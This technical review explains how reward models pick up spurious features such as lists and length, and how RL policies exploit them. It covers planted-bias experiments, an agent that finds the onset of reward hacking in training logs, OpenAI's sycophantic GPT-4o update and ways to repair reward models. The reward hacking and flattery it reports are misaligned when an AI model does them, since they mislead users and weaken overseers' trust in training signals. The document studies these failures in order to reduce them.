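In every earlier accuracy test, the model that adds 0.80 points picked the same response as a model that ignores lists. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while the trained policy depends on the size of the gap. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore train different policies. Doubling all of the second model's scores would raise the share of responses with lists from 73% to 97% at β = 0.5.

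The score alone does not reveal reward hacking. Suppose half of the starting model's answers read as correct to the reward model trained at p = 0.9, which gives such answers 0.83 extra points. Optimizing against this reward model at β = 0.5 raises their share to 84% and the average score by 0.92 points. Lists account for 0.64 of those points, or 69% of the apparent improvement. A reward model trained at p = 0.5, which gives no points for lists and 1.27 for perceived correctness, would have raised the share of answers that read as correct to 93%.

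If lists are correlated with content, the share of answers that contain them can rise even when the reward model ignores lists. Suppose 30% of the answers that read as correct have lists, compared with 10% of the others. Training against the reward model from p = 0.5 then raises the overall share of answers with lists from 20% to 29%, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that read as correct, and those have lists more often. If a feature becomes more common during training, that is a reason to test the reward model, but it does not prove that the reward model relies on the feature.

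The formula describes where ideal training ends, and real runs often stop earlier. But changes of this size occur in practice. If the starting model in the dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues used lists as often as its preference data did, the rise from 8% to about 50% multiplied the odds of a list by about 11.5.

### How optimization breaks the correlation

The reward model learned to give higher scores to answers with lists because lists usually accompanied correct answers in its training data. Nobody wrote those answers to earn a high score from this reward model, but a policy in training is optimized for that score, and it can often add a list more easily than it can correct an answer.

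In a hypothetical example, a model always answers half of its prompts correctly and always fails on the other half. It uses lists in 36% of its correct answers and 4% of its wrong ones, so 90% of the answers with lists are correct. Reinforcement learning can't teach the model to solve the prompts it fails if it never produces a correct answer to them, but the 1.20-point bonus for lists applies to every prompt.

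| | Correct answers with a list | Wrong answers with a list | Share of listed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 4% | 90% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 86% | 31% | 73% |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 99% | 84% | 54% |

The model is still right half the time in every row. After the stronger training, knowing that an answer contains a list barely helps predict whether it is correct, but the reward model still adds 1.20 points for the list.

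A correlation measured on an audit set may therefore not hold for the responses the policy eventually writes. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap. The learned rewards in the simulated robot tasks failed because of the same gap.

### Length, the first well-studied case

Researchers noticed early that language models write longer responses after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences). They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps.

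To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped the outputs by length into 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each range. They then trained other policies without a reward model, using a reward that was highest at a target length and fell as responses became shorter or longer.

| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate after PPO | Win rate with length-only reward |
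|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To measure win rates, language models compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's. A reward that measured only length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because the outputs from before and after training overlapped little in length, which left few to compare. A second run, with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, allowed a better comparison. In that run, 15% of the gain was not due to length, so length still accounted for most of it.

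The judges may have favoured long answers, but this can't fully explain the success of the length-only reward. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer answers on WebGPT than the length-only policy did (141 tokens on average, against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. The length-only reward also did worse when the researchers removed the KL penalty, although the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to add content to make its answers longer. If so, optimizing for length alone also made the answers more informative.

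Varying the KL penalty gives a rough check of the formula, which predicts that a higher β will reduce every change that training makes. Tripling β cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed the length on the other two datasets. Reward fell on all three, and the resulting policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with standard PPO, so the larger penalty also held back improvements that the judges valued.

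Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72.

Newer reward models can show the same pattern. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between reward and length for a standard reward model trained on Skywork preference data, which the paper describes as having no explicit preference for length. The paper's debiasing method lowered the correlation only to 0.468, the best result among the methods compared. These correlations don't measure how much the models rely on length.

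Training experiments give more direct evidence about what policies do. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a leading Skywork reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the results on two chat benchmarks that use language models as judges.

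| Model and benchmark | Average length in tokens | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 1,139 → 2,374 | 66.6 → 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |

Responses at least doubled in length in every row. The smaller model improved greatly on one benchmark and got worse on the other, so whether a developer noticed a problem could depend on which benchmark they used. Most of the added length was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues scaled down the rewards of long responses, the larger model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens. Length penalties can have side effects, however.

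The reward model in this experiment was also one of the five that *One Bias After Another* tested on mathematics answers, where several of the newer models penalized padding. The two results are compatible because a long answer to an open question may add examples and qualifications that raise its score, whereas the padding in the mathematics test added nothing to a correct solution. A reward model can therefore pass a verbosity test on one type of question and still train a policy to write much longer answers on another.

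### Known biases in a grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit a spurious feature, because true quality is hard to measure and a reward model may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems with CHERRL, a setup that adds a known bias to the reward.

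In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria. CHERRL adds a bonus to that grade:

reward = clean grade + α × b,

where b is 1 if a second language model detects the target feature and 0 if it does not. In the main experiments α was 0.5, which is large for a clean grade that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers put these biases directly into the grader, not into preference data. CHERRL can therefore show how a policy exploits a bias, but not how a reward model learns one from preference pairs.

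Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. On each dataset they tested four biases, which favoured particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not learn the friendly closing on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there at the start of training.

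They tracked the gap between the full reward and the clean grade, and the share of top-scoring responses with the target feature. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both had crossed a threshold. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common step.

They also used the first 60 training steps, before any hacking, to calculate an odds ratio between having the feature and earning a clean grade above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that a grade above 0.5 was more likely when the feature was present.

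| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Friendly closing, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking generally began earlier when the feature was correlated with genuine success. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good responses tend to have the feature, rewarding them also makes the feature more common, whereas training towards better responses works against a feature that is correlated with failure. The first case resembles a correlation learned from preference data, where lists accompany correct answers.

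Six runs are too few to establish that explanation. The two slowest cases are both self-praise, which may have been rare at the start. Under the formula, that rarity would probably matter, because multiplying the odds of a feature by 11 has little visible effect if it appears in one response in 10,000.

A larger bonus made the favoured words spread sooner on HealthBench. They reached a fifth of responses at step 139 when α was 0.3, step 93 when it was 0.5 and step 80 when it was 1.0. Bonus size made little difference to the three-part format on VerInstruct, which reached a fifth of responses at steps 171, 171 and 169. The policy's limited ability to produce the format may explain this. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%.

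Exploiting the biases also made the policies worse at their tasks. Training on VerInstruct without a bias raised the score on a separate instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, but the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, unbiased training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the hacked policies scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Scores on Arena-Hard changed much less, so the damage might not have been visible on a general chat benchmark.

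### Dating the onset from training logs

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test detectors, because they know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built a language model agent that searches the training logs for signs of hacking. It can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and full reward, but not the clean grade or the bonus. The agent compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began.

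The best version's alert was off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also raised an alert in every run, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, raised no alert in three of the six runs, and showing it the reward did not help. Many of these biases are hard to recognize in a single response. A friendly closing, for example, looks suspicious only when it starts to appear across many responses.

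The agents were better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. One version dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within a step of the reference, but mislabelled it as a format template. A developer who acted on that label might have removed the wrong incentive.

Wang and colleagues compare six runs, all of which contained hacking, and give no results for runs without it. The experiment therefore shows how well the agent identifies when hacking occurred, but not how often it would report hacking where there was none. The two settings in which the policy never exploited the bias would have been a natural first test of this.

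### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has published two accounts of a reward changing a deployed model in unintended ways. The evidence in both is weaker than in CHERRL because OpenAI did not know about the problem in advance and combined many changes in each model.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

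OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the update's release, offline evaluations generally looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the positive results.

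The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift.

This explanation fits the formula, because a new reward for agreement can change a policy a lot even if it is only one part of the total. It also fits the experiments on sycophancy in preference data, although thumbs ratings judge single responses rather than pairs. But the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. The favourable user trials are also ambiguous evidence of quality, because people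 who give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them may also prefer an agreeable model in a trial.

### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

The second case involves a much less harmful feature but has better measurements. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors.

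OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in a personality setting called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The word was therefore almost 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, so the concentration alone does not show that a reward was responsible.

The company then examined the reward it had used to train this personality, comparing responses to the same task with and without the two words. Responses with the words scored higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This was a correlation and not a counterfactual test, so it does not show that the words themselves raised the scores. Responses that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Training would make the word more common whether the reward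 favoured the word itself or only the playfulness that came with it.

During training, OpenAI also tracked the words in samples generated without the Nerdy instructions. The words became more common there by nearly the same proportion as in samples with the instructions, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible because the same model generates both sets of samples, so training on one changes parameters also used for the other. However, something else in the training could have raised both rates.

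There may also be a feedback loop. If a model starts using a word more often and its responses become training data for later models, those models may use the word even more. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it does not report how much they contributed to the model's use of those words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to suppress them.

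## Reducing the dependence and checking that it is gone

OpenAI could filter "goblin" out of its training data because a search finds every instance and few answers need the word. Filtering doesn't work for length or lists, since many good answers are long or contain lists. A fix has to leave such answers in the data but stop the reward model from scoring them higher just because they are long or contain lists.

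Most of the repairs discussed here add preference pairs to the training data, while others adjust the scores of a finished reward model. Several clearly reduce reliance on the feature they target. There is much less evidence that they improve a policy trained on the repaired reward model, because optimization can shift to another feature that nobody measured.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features, and a coin flip decides which one gets the "chosen" label. Training uses the same loss function for ties and ordinary pairs.

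A reward model cannot predict which response wins a tie, because a coin flip decides it. If the model scores both responses equally, its loss is 0.69 whichever one wins. If it scores the response with a list 1.20 points higher, its loss is 0.26 when that response wins and 1.46 when it loses, an average of 0.86. The model can therefore reduce its average loss on ties only by giving the two responses more similar scores.

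This pressure affects only the spurious weights. The two responses have the same core features, so the weight on correctness makes no difference to the loss on a tie. In the notation of the earlier derivation, the random labels make the average feature difference zero, while Σ gains only in its spurious entries. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, the linearized optimum becomes

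[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ = (2α/β) μ.

The labels have to be random. If the response without a list won every tie, the model would learn to penalize lists.

The table shows the effect on the list example at p = 0.9, calculated exactly rather than with the small-lead approximation. Each tie pairs two answers that look equally correct, one with a list and one without. The last column applies the policy formula with β = 0.5 to a starting model that uses lists in 20% of its responses.

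| Ties in the training data | Weight on perceived correctness | Weight on the list | Responses with lists after policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.20 | 73% |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.76 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.43 | 37% |
| 70% | 1.15 | 0.23 | 28% |

With 25% ties, perceived correctness outweighs the presence of a list, so the reward model picks the correct answer in 85% of pairs at any co-occurrence rate p. The original model's accuracy was 90% at p = 0.9 but only 50% at p = 0.5, so ties can reduce accuracy somewhat where the old correlation still holds. The model trained with 25% ties also still adds 0.76 points for a list, which is enough to put lists in more than half of the trained policy's responses. An accuracy test would not detect this remaining preference for lists.

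### How far the weight should fall

Moya and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much of the spurious weight remains:

remaining share ≤ αλ₀ / [αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²].

Here λ₀ is the average squared difference in each spurious feature among the ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity among the ties. The formula assumes that both averages are the same for every spurious feature and that differences in separate features are uncorrelated.

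When α = 0.75 and σ² is five times λ₀, the limit is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.375, so making a quarter of the pairs ties removes at least 62.5% of the spurious weight. For lists, σ²/λ₀ would be 5 if every tie differed in lists but only a fifth of the ordinary pairs did. In the list example, every pair differs in lists, so the ratio is 1 and at most 75% of the weight remains. The exact calculation gives 63%.

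The limit depends on the same small-lead approximation as the two-channel theorem. Moya and colleagues found that it matched their linear models. They had no formula for the neural network with the hidden shortcut, but ties had an effect in the same direction. The network was more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it, and at α = 0.75 ties reduced this gap from about 0.7 to 0.45. Accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 0.25 to 0.7. The benefit was small with little training data and grew with more, as expected if extra data reduces only the estimation error.

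### Choosing between hotels

The test closest to ordinary practice had a language model choose between invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance and rating. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on value but correlated with it in training.

To make ties, the researchers looked for hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant attributes differed as much as possible. They set α to 0.3 without tuning it, which by the paper's definition means that ties made up 70% of the training mixture.

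| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Adding ties recovered more than 22 points when the correlation was reversed and lost none under the original correlation. The model with ties still lost almost 10 points when the correlation was suppressed, so it may still depend on the irrelevant attributes.

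This model did better with the correlation reversed than with it suppressed, which is odd because any remaining reliance on the correlation should have made it do worse. Training might have taught the model the reverse shortcut, but then its accuracy under the original correlation should have fallen. The test sets may simply differ in difficulty.

The experiment is good evidence that ties can work in a language model when researchers know exactly which attributes are irrelevant. They rarely know this for natural preference data, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem.

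### Picking the ties that matter

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes three of the original method's four authors, relies on this fact to use fewer ties. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Take winning responses and change only their spurious features, so that each original and its edited copy form a candidate tie.
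3. Measure the tie's margin m, which is the difference between the two scores.
4. Keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.
5. Label them by coin flip and train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus these ties.

For log-linear policies, under an assumption about how the candidates' features are distributed, the expected reduction in reliance from a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's margin. A tie with a margin of 2 points should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. A larger margin makes the push stronger and more likely to be in a useful direction.

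The paper also ranks ties using influence functions. This is more precise in theory than ranking by margin but takes much more computation, since margins can be calculated from the model's scores alone. The two methods performed similarly in most of the experiments.

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 candidate ties. One test was a version of the hotel task with seven irrelevant attributes. The other paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the safe one always won. The researchers inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each response, and the safe one had more of them in about 97.5% of training pairs.

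The table reports accuracy on test pairs in which the planted features are unrelated to quality. The last column gives a typical score gap between two equally good responses, calculated as the square root of the paper's measure of reliance.

| Task | Ties added | Accuracy without the correlation | Typical gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | None | 73.4% | 5.2 |
| Hotels | 500 at random | 85.7% | 2.3 |
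| Hotels | 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| Hotels | All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.7 |
| Diamonds | None | 71.1% | 4.5 |
| Diamonds | 500 at random | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| Diamonds | 500 with the largest margins | 81.3% | 1.4 |
| Diamonds | All 2,000 | 84.0% | 0.8 |

On test sets with the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels and 68.4% on diamonds, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random ties. High accuracy on these sets is not enough to show that the shortcut is gone, because a model that had learned to prefer fewer diamonds would also do well on them. That model would do badly when diamonds are unrelated to safety, so the table is better evidence that the ties removed the shortcut.

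With all 2,000 ties, the repair lowered accuracy under the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6% on diamonds but left it about the same on hotels. The selected ties also worked better in a repeat with a larger Qwen model, but that repeat used only one random seed.

A model can become more accurate without relying less on irrelevant features, so reliance has to be measured directly. When the researchers continued training the original model with ties instead of starting again, its accuracy on uncorrelated hotels rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the typical score gap between equally good hotels also grew, from 5.2 to 5.7 points. The diamond task showed the same pattern. Continued training may have spread all the scores further apart, so that core features decided more comparisons even though irrelevant features moved the score as much as before.

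Selecting ties by margin could make a reward model less sensitive to quality outside controlled tasks. In the controlled tasks, a program swapped the hotel attributes or deleted the diamonds, so the edits couldn't change quality. If a language model made the edits, some of the largest margins would probably come from copies it had accidentally made worse, and the reward model would be trained to treat those pairs as ties. Anyone using this method on natural data would need to check the selected ties especially carefully.

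### Other repairs and what they need to know

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual data augmentation to repair reward models. They fine-tuned the models on new preference pairs in which they had changed the features under study. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average miscalibration fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

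The models therefore came much closer to favouring each feature as often as people do, but improved less at predicting which version people would favour in a particular pair. For comparison, an average of 22% of human votes went against the majority across the five features. Closing part of the remaining gap may require learning when jargon or a list is useful, which a model can't do just by scoring that feature higher or lower in general.

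Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) also use counterfactual augmentation, in a method designed specifically to reduce dependence on length. The method has to vary length separately from content, which is difficult.

RRM, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, requires the least knowledge of the problem because developers don't have to name the spurious features. It pairs a prompt with two answers written for other prompts and trains the reward model to treat them as equally good. Neither answers the question, so they are about equally unhelpful, even if they differ greatly in length, tone or formatting.

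However, *Selective Tie Learning* points out that two such responses usually differ in core features as well. For example, one may be a correct proof and the other a muddled recipe. Training the model to score them equally also affects the core weights, so the argument that ties affect only spurious directions doesn't apply. RRM may still work, but its effect on core features needs testing.

Other methods change a reward model's output without retraining it. *One Bias After Another* uses a linear probe to locate a feature in the model's internal state and subtracts that feature's contribution to the score. The length calibration by Huang and colleagues predicts the reward from length alone and subtracts that prediction from the score.

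| Repair | When it acts | What developers must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | During training | Which changes leave quality the same |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | During training | Which features to change and which version should win |
| Length-specific counterfactuals | During training | How to change length separately from content |
| RRM | During training | That responses to other prompts are equally unhelpful |
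| Linear probe | When scoring | The feature, and examples that reveal it inside the model |
| Length calibration | When scoring | How length is related to quality |

Methods that act during scoring take less compute, and developers can easily undo them. But developers have to estimate how much to subtract from the score, and an estimate from one set of responses may be wrong for another.

### Removing one bias can increase another

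Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one feature can shift optimization to a related one, an effect they call reward bias substitution. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum shows how this can happen even if the correction is perfect.

In an invented example, 40% of a starting model's answers are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, 10% are long and confident, and 10% are short and hedged. The reward model adds 1.20 points for a long answer and 0.80 for a confident one, and β is 0.5.

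| Policy | Long responses | Confident responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% |
| Trained with both bonuses | 83% | 62% |
| Trained after removing the length bonus | 30% | 83% |

The bonus for confidence is 0.80 points in both training runs. In the first run, the larger bonus for length limits confidence because most long answers hedge. Without the length bonus, the policy's answers become shorter, as intended, but also much more confident.

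If length and confidence had been independent in the starting model, 83% of responses would have been confident in both runs. Whether this correction to the reward model causes substitution therefore depends on the starting model.

### Six outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair's effect by comparing the policies trained before and after it. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one became more or less common.

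| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts a change in either direction, so a repair that made answers shorter and also less flattering would be a contaminated success, even though most people would be pleased with it. Developers should therefore report whether each feature increased or decreased, as well as the category.

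A repair can overcorrect by subtracting too much or by removing something useful, such as the explanations that make some answers long. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several fractions of the full correction. If some fraction improves the true reward, the full correction was too large. If none does, the feature was probably carrying useful information.

The category can also depend on the audit set used to design the repair. A length correction fitted to human labels may subtract a different amount than one fitted to a language model's labels, and the two corrections may lead to different outcomes.

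### Why an audit set can't settle the question

The outcome of a repair depends on what the policy writes after training, not on the responses in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on the audit set can give no information about that outcome. They construct four starting models and keep the reward model, the repair, the audit set and the true reward the same. Every possible score on the audit set is then identical across the four cases, but one case ends in successful mitigation, one in contaminated success, one in substitution and one in overcorrection.

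Better labels wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit set. More features or test pairs wouldn't help either, because the difference lies in the starting model. In the example with hedged answers, an auditor could measure both bonuses exactly and still not know whether confidence would rise.

This result shows only what can happen, so audit scores may still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for policies that chose the best of several responses and 0.61 for policies trained with PPO. A developer could reasonably use accuracy to discard poor reward models, but not to certify that a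 particular repair worked.

### A length penalty and overconfidence

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response and compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The researchers also had the model state its confidence, and the AUROC in the table measures how well that confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

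| Measure | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | unchanged | unchanged |

The penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the model answered fewer questions correctly and became more confident. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

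The result meets the paper's definition of harmful substitution, but the mechanism is less certain. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models tend to penalize hedging, so optimization may have pushed the model to sound more confident. The penalty may also have made the model leave out words it needed to reach the right answer, which would be closer to overcorrection, with higher confidence as a side effect. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also removing the reward for confidence and checking whether accuracy still falls.

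The setup may also have made harm more likely. The penalty was a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length. Training limited responses to 256 tokens, so the runs without a penalty had little room to produce overly long ones. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that ordinary checks miss, but it does not show that a well-chosen penalty would do the same in a run where responses had become much too long.

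Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, but a separate analysis suggests that a penalty on length could favour it in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

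### Retesting published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' length calibration on five reward models. When they pooled responses to all AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037.

A policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt, and the result was different when the correlation between length and reward was measured within each prompt. On AlpacaEval, all four of the newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, which for three of them was stronger than the original correlation. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation, which was stronger than before for the four newer ones. Pooling had mixed differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, the problem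 described earlier for correlation tests.

The researchers then used the reward models to select the best of several responses. After the correction, the win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than before in two cases and higher in two others. Accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. The linear probe from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving results for four of five reward models and worsening them for the fifth. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer co-wrote that paper and also worked on the retest.

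These results show that a correlation near zero is weak evidence that a correction worked, especially when the method sets that correlation to zero by construction. It doesn't follow that the published corrections generally fail.

A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found the same gap in the evidence.

| Evidence in the surveyed works | Number |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
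| Policy improved, but changes in other spurious features were not fully reported | 12 |
| No measurement of how the repair changed the policy's true reward | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row, including the mostly successful linear probe, are there because of the retests. The 12 works in the second row may well have found good repairs, but they can't rule out that another bias grew at the same time. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

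### Measuring the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a repair on what a policy writes after optimization. A developer would either train one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, or use each reward model to choose the best of many sampled responses. The second option takes less compute because it needs no policy training.

The developer would then compare the two sets of responses on true quality and on several features that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with two or more starting models from different families, because the same repair can affect each one differently.

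Two further checks can prevent misinterpretation. The first is to report the spread of scores before and after the repair. If the repair halves all score differences, the policy behaves as if β had doubled, so every feature will change less during training. This could look like a reduction in bias when the optimization was only weaker. The second is to measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's specification, since a similar judge may reward the same mistakes.

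Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements on the optimized policies are enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from the fact that those measurements define the outcome categories. The measurements are difficult to obtain in practice, because true quality is hardest to measure for the open-ended responses that developers need reward models to judge. However many features a developer tracks, a good result shows only that none of those features took over.

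### Does tie training escape the objection?

Tie training has one advantage over subtracting a bonus from a finished score, which leaves the rest of the score unchanged. It refits all the model's weights, so the weight on correctness can grow as the weight on lists falls, as it does in the first table.

Refitting can also increase the weight on another spurious feature. Suppose that in the list example, an answer has bold headings if and only if it has a list. At p = 0.9, the ordinary pairs then determine only the sum of the two bonuses, which is 1.20 points. A developer who suspects lists adds ties in which only one answer has a list but both have the same headings.

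The best-fitting model now gives lists no points and headings the full 1.20. This fits the ties perfectly and the ordinary pairs as well as before, so it happens however few ties there are. The model would fully pass a counterfactual test on lists, yet it would rank pairs like those in its training data exactly as before. If lists and headings overlapped less closely, only part of the weight would move to headings.

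If the ties changed the list and the headings together, the total bonus would shrink as it does in the first table. Ties therefore protect against substitution among the features they vary, but not against a shift to features they don't vary. This is a reason to use methods like RRM, whose ties vary many features at once, even though their effect on core features is less certain.

The existing experiments can't show how serious the problem is. In the second hotel task, the ties changed all seven attributes that correlated with quality, and in the other task the diamonds were the only planted feature. In both tasks, the experiments measured how models scored prepared responses, not what the trained models wrote. The impossibility proof by Lamparth and colleagues covers corrections to a score. It doesn't directly apply to changes in the training data, but they argue that methods that make such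 changes need the same measurements on the resulting policies.

Researchers could test tie training directly by planting two features that usually occur together, building ties for only one of them, and measuring how much the model relies on each. They would then train policies from at least two starting models, with and without the ties, on tasks where a program can check the answers. Tie training would pass if the targeted feature became less common in the policies' responses, the other feature did not become more common, and the share of correct answers held steady or rose.
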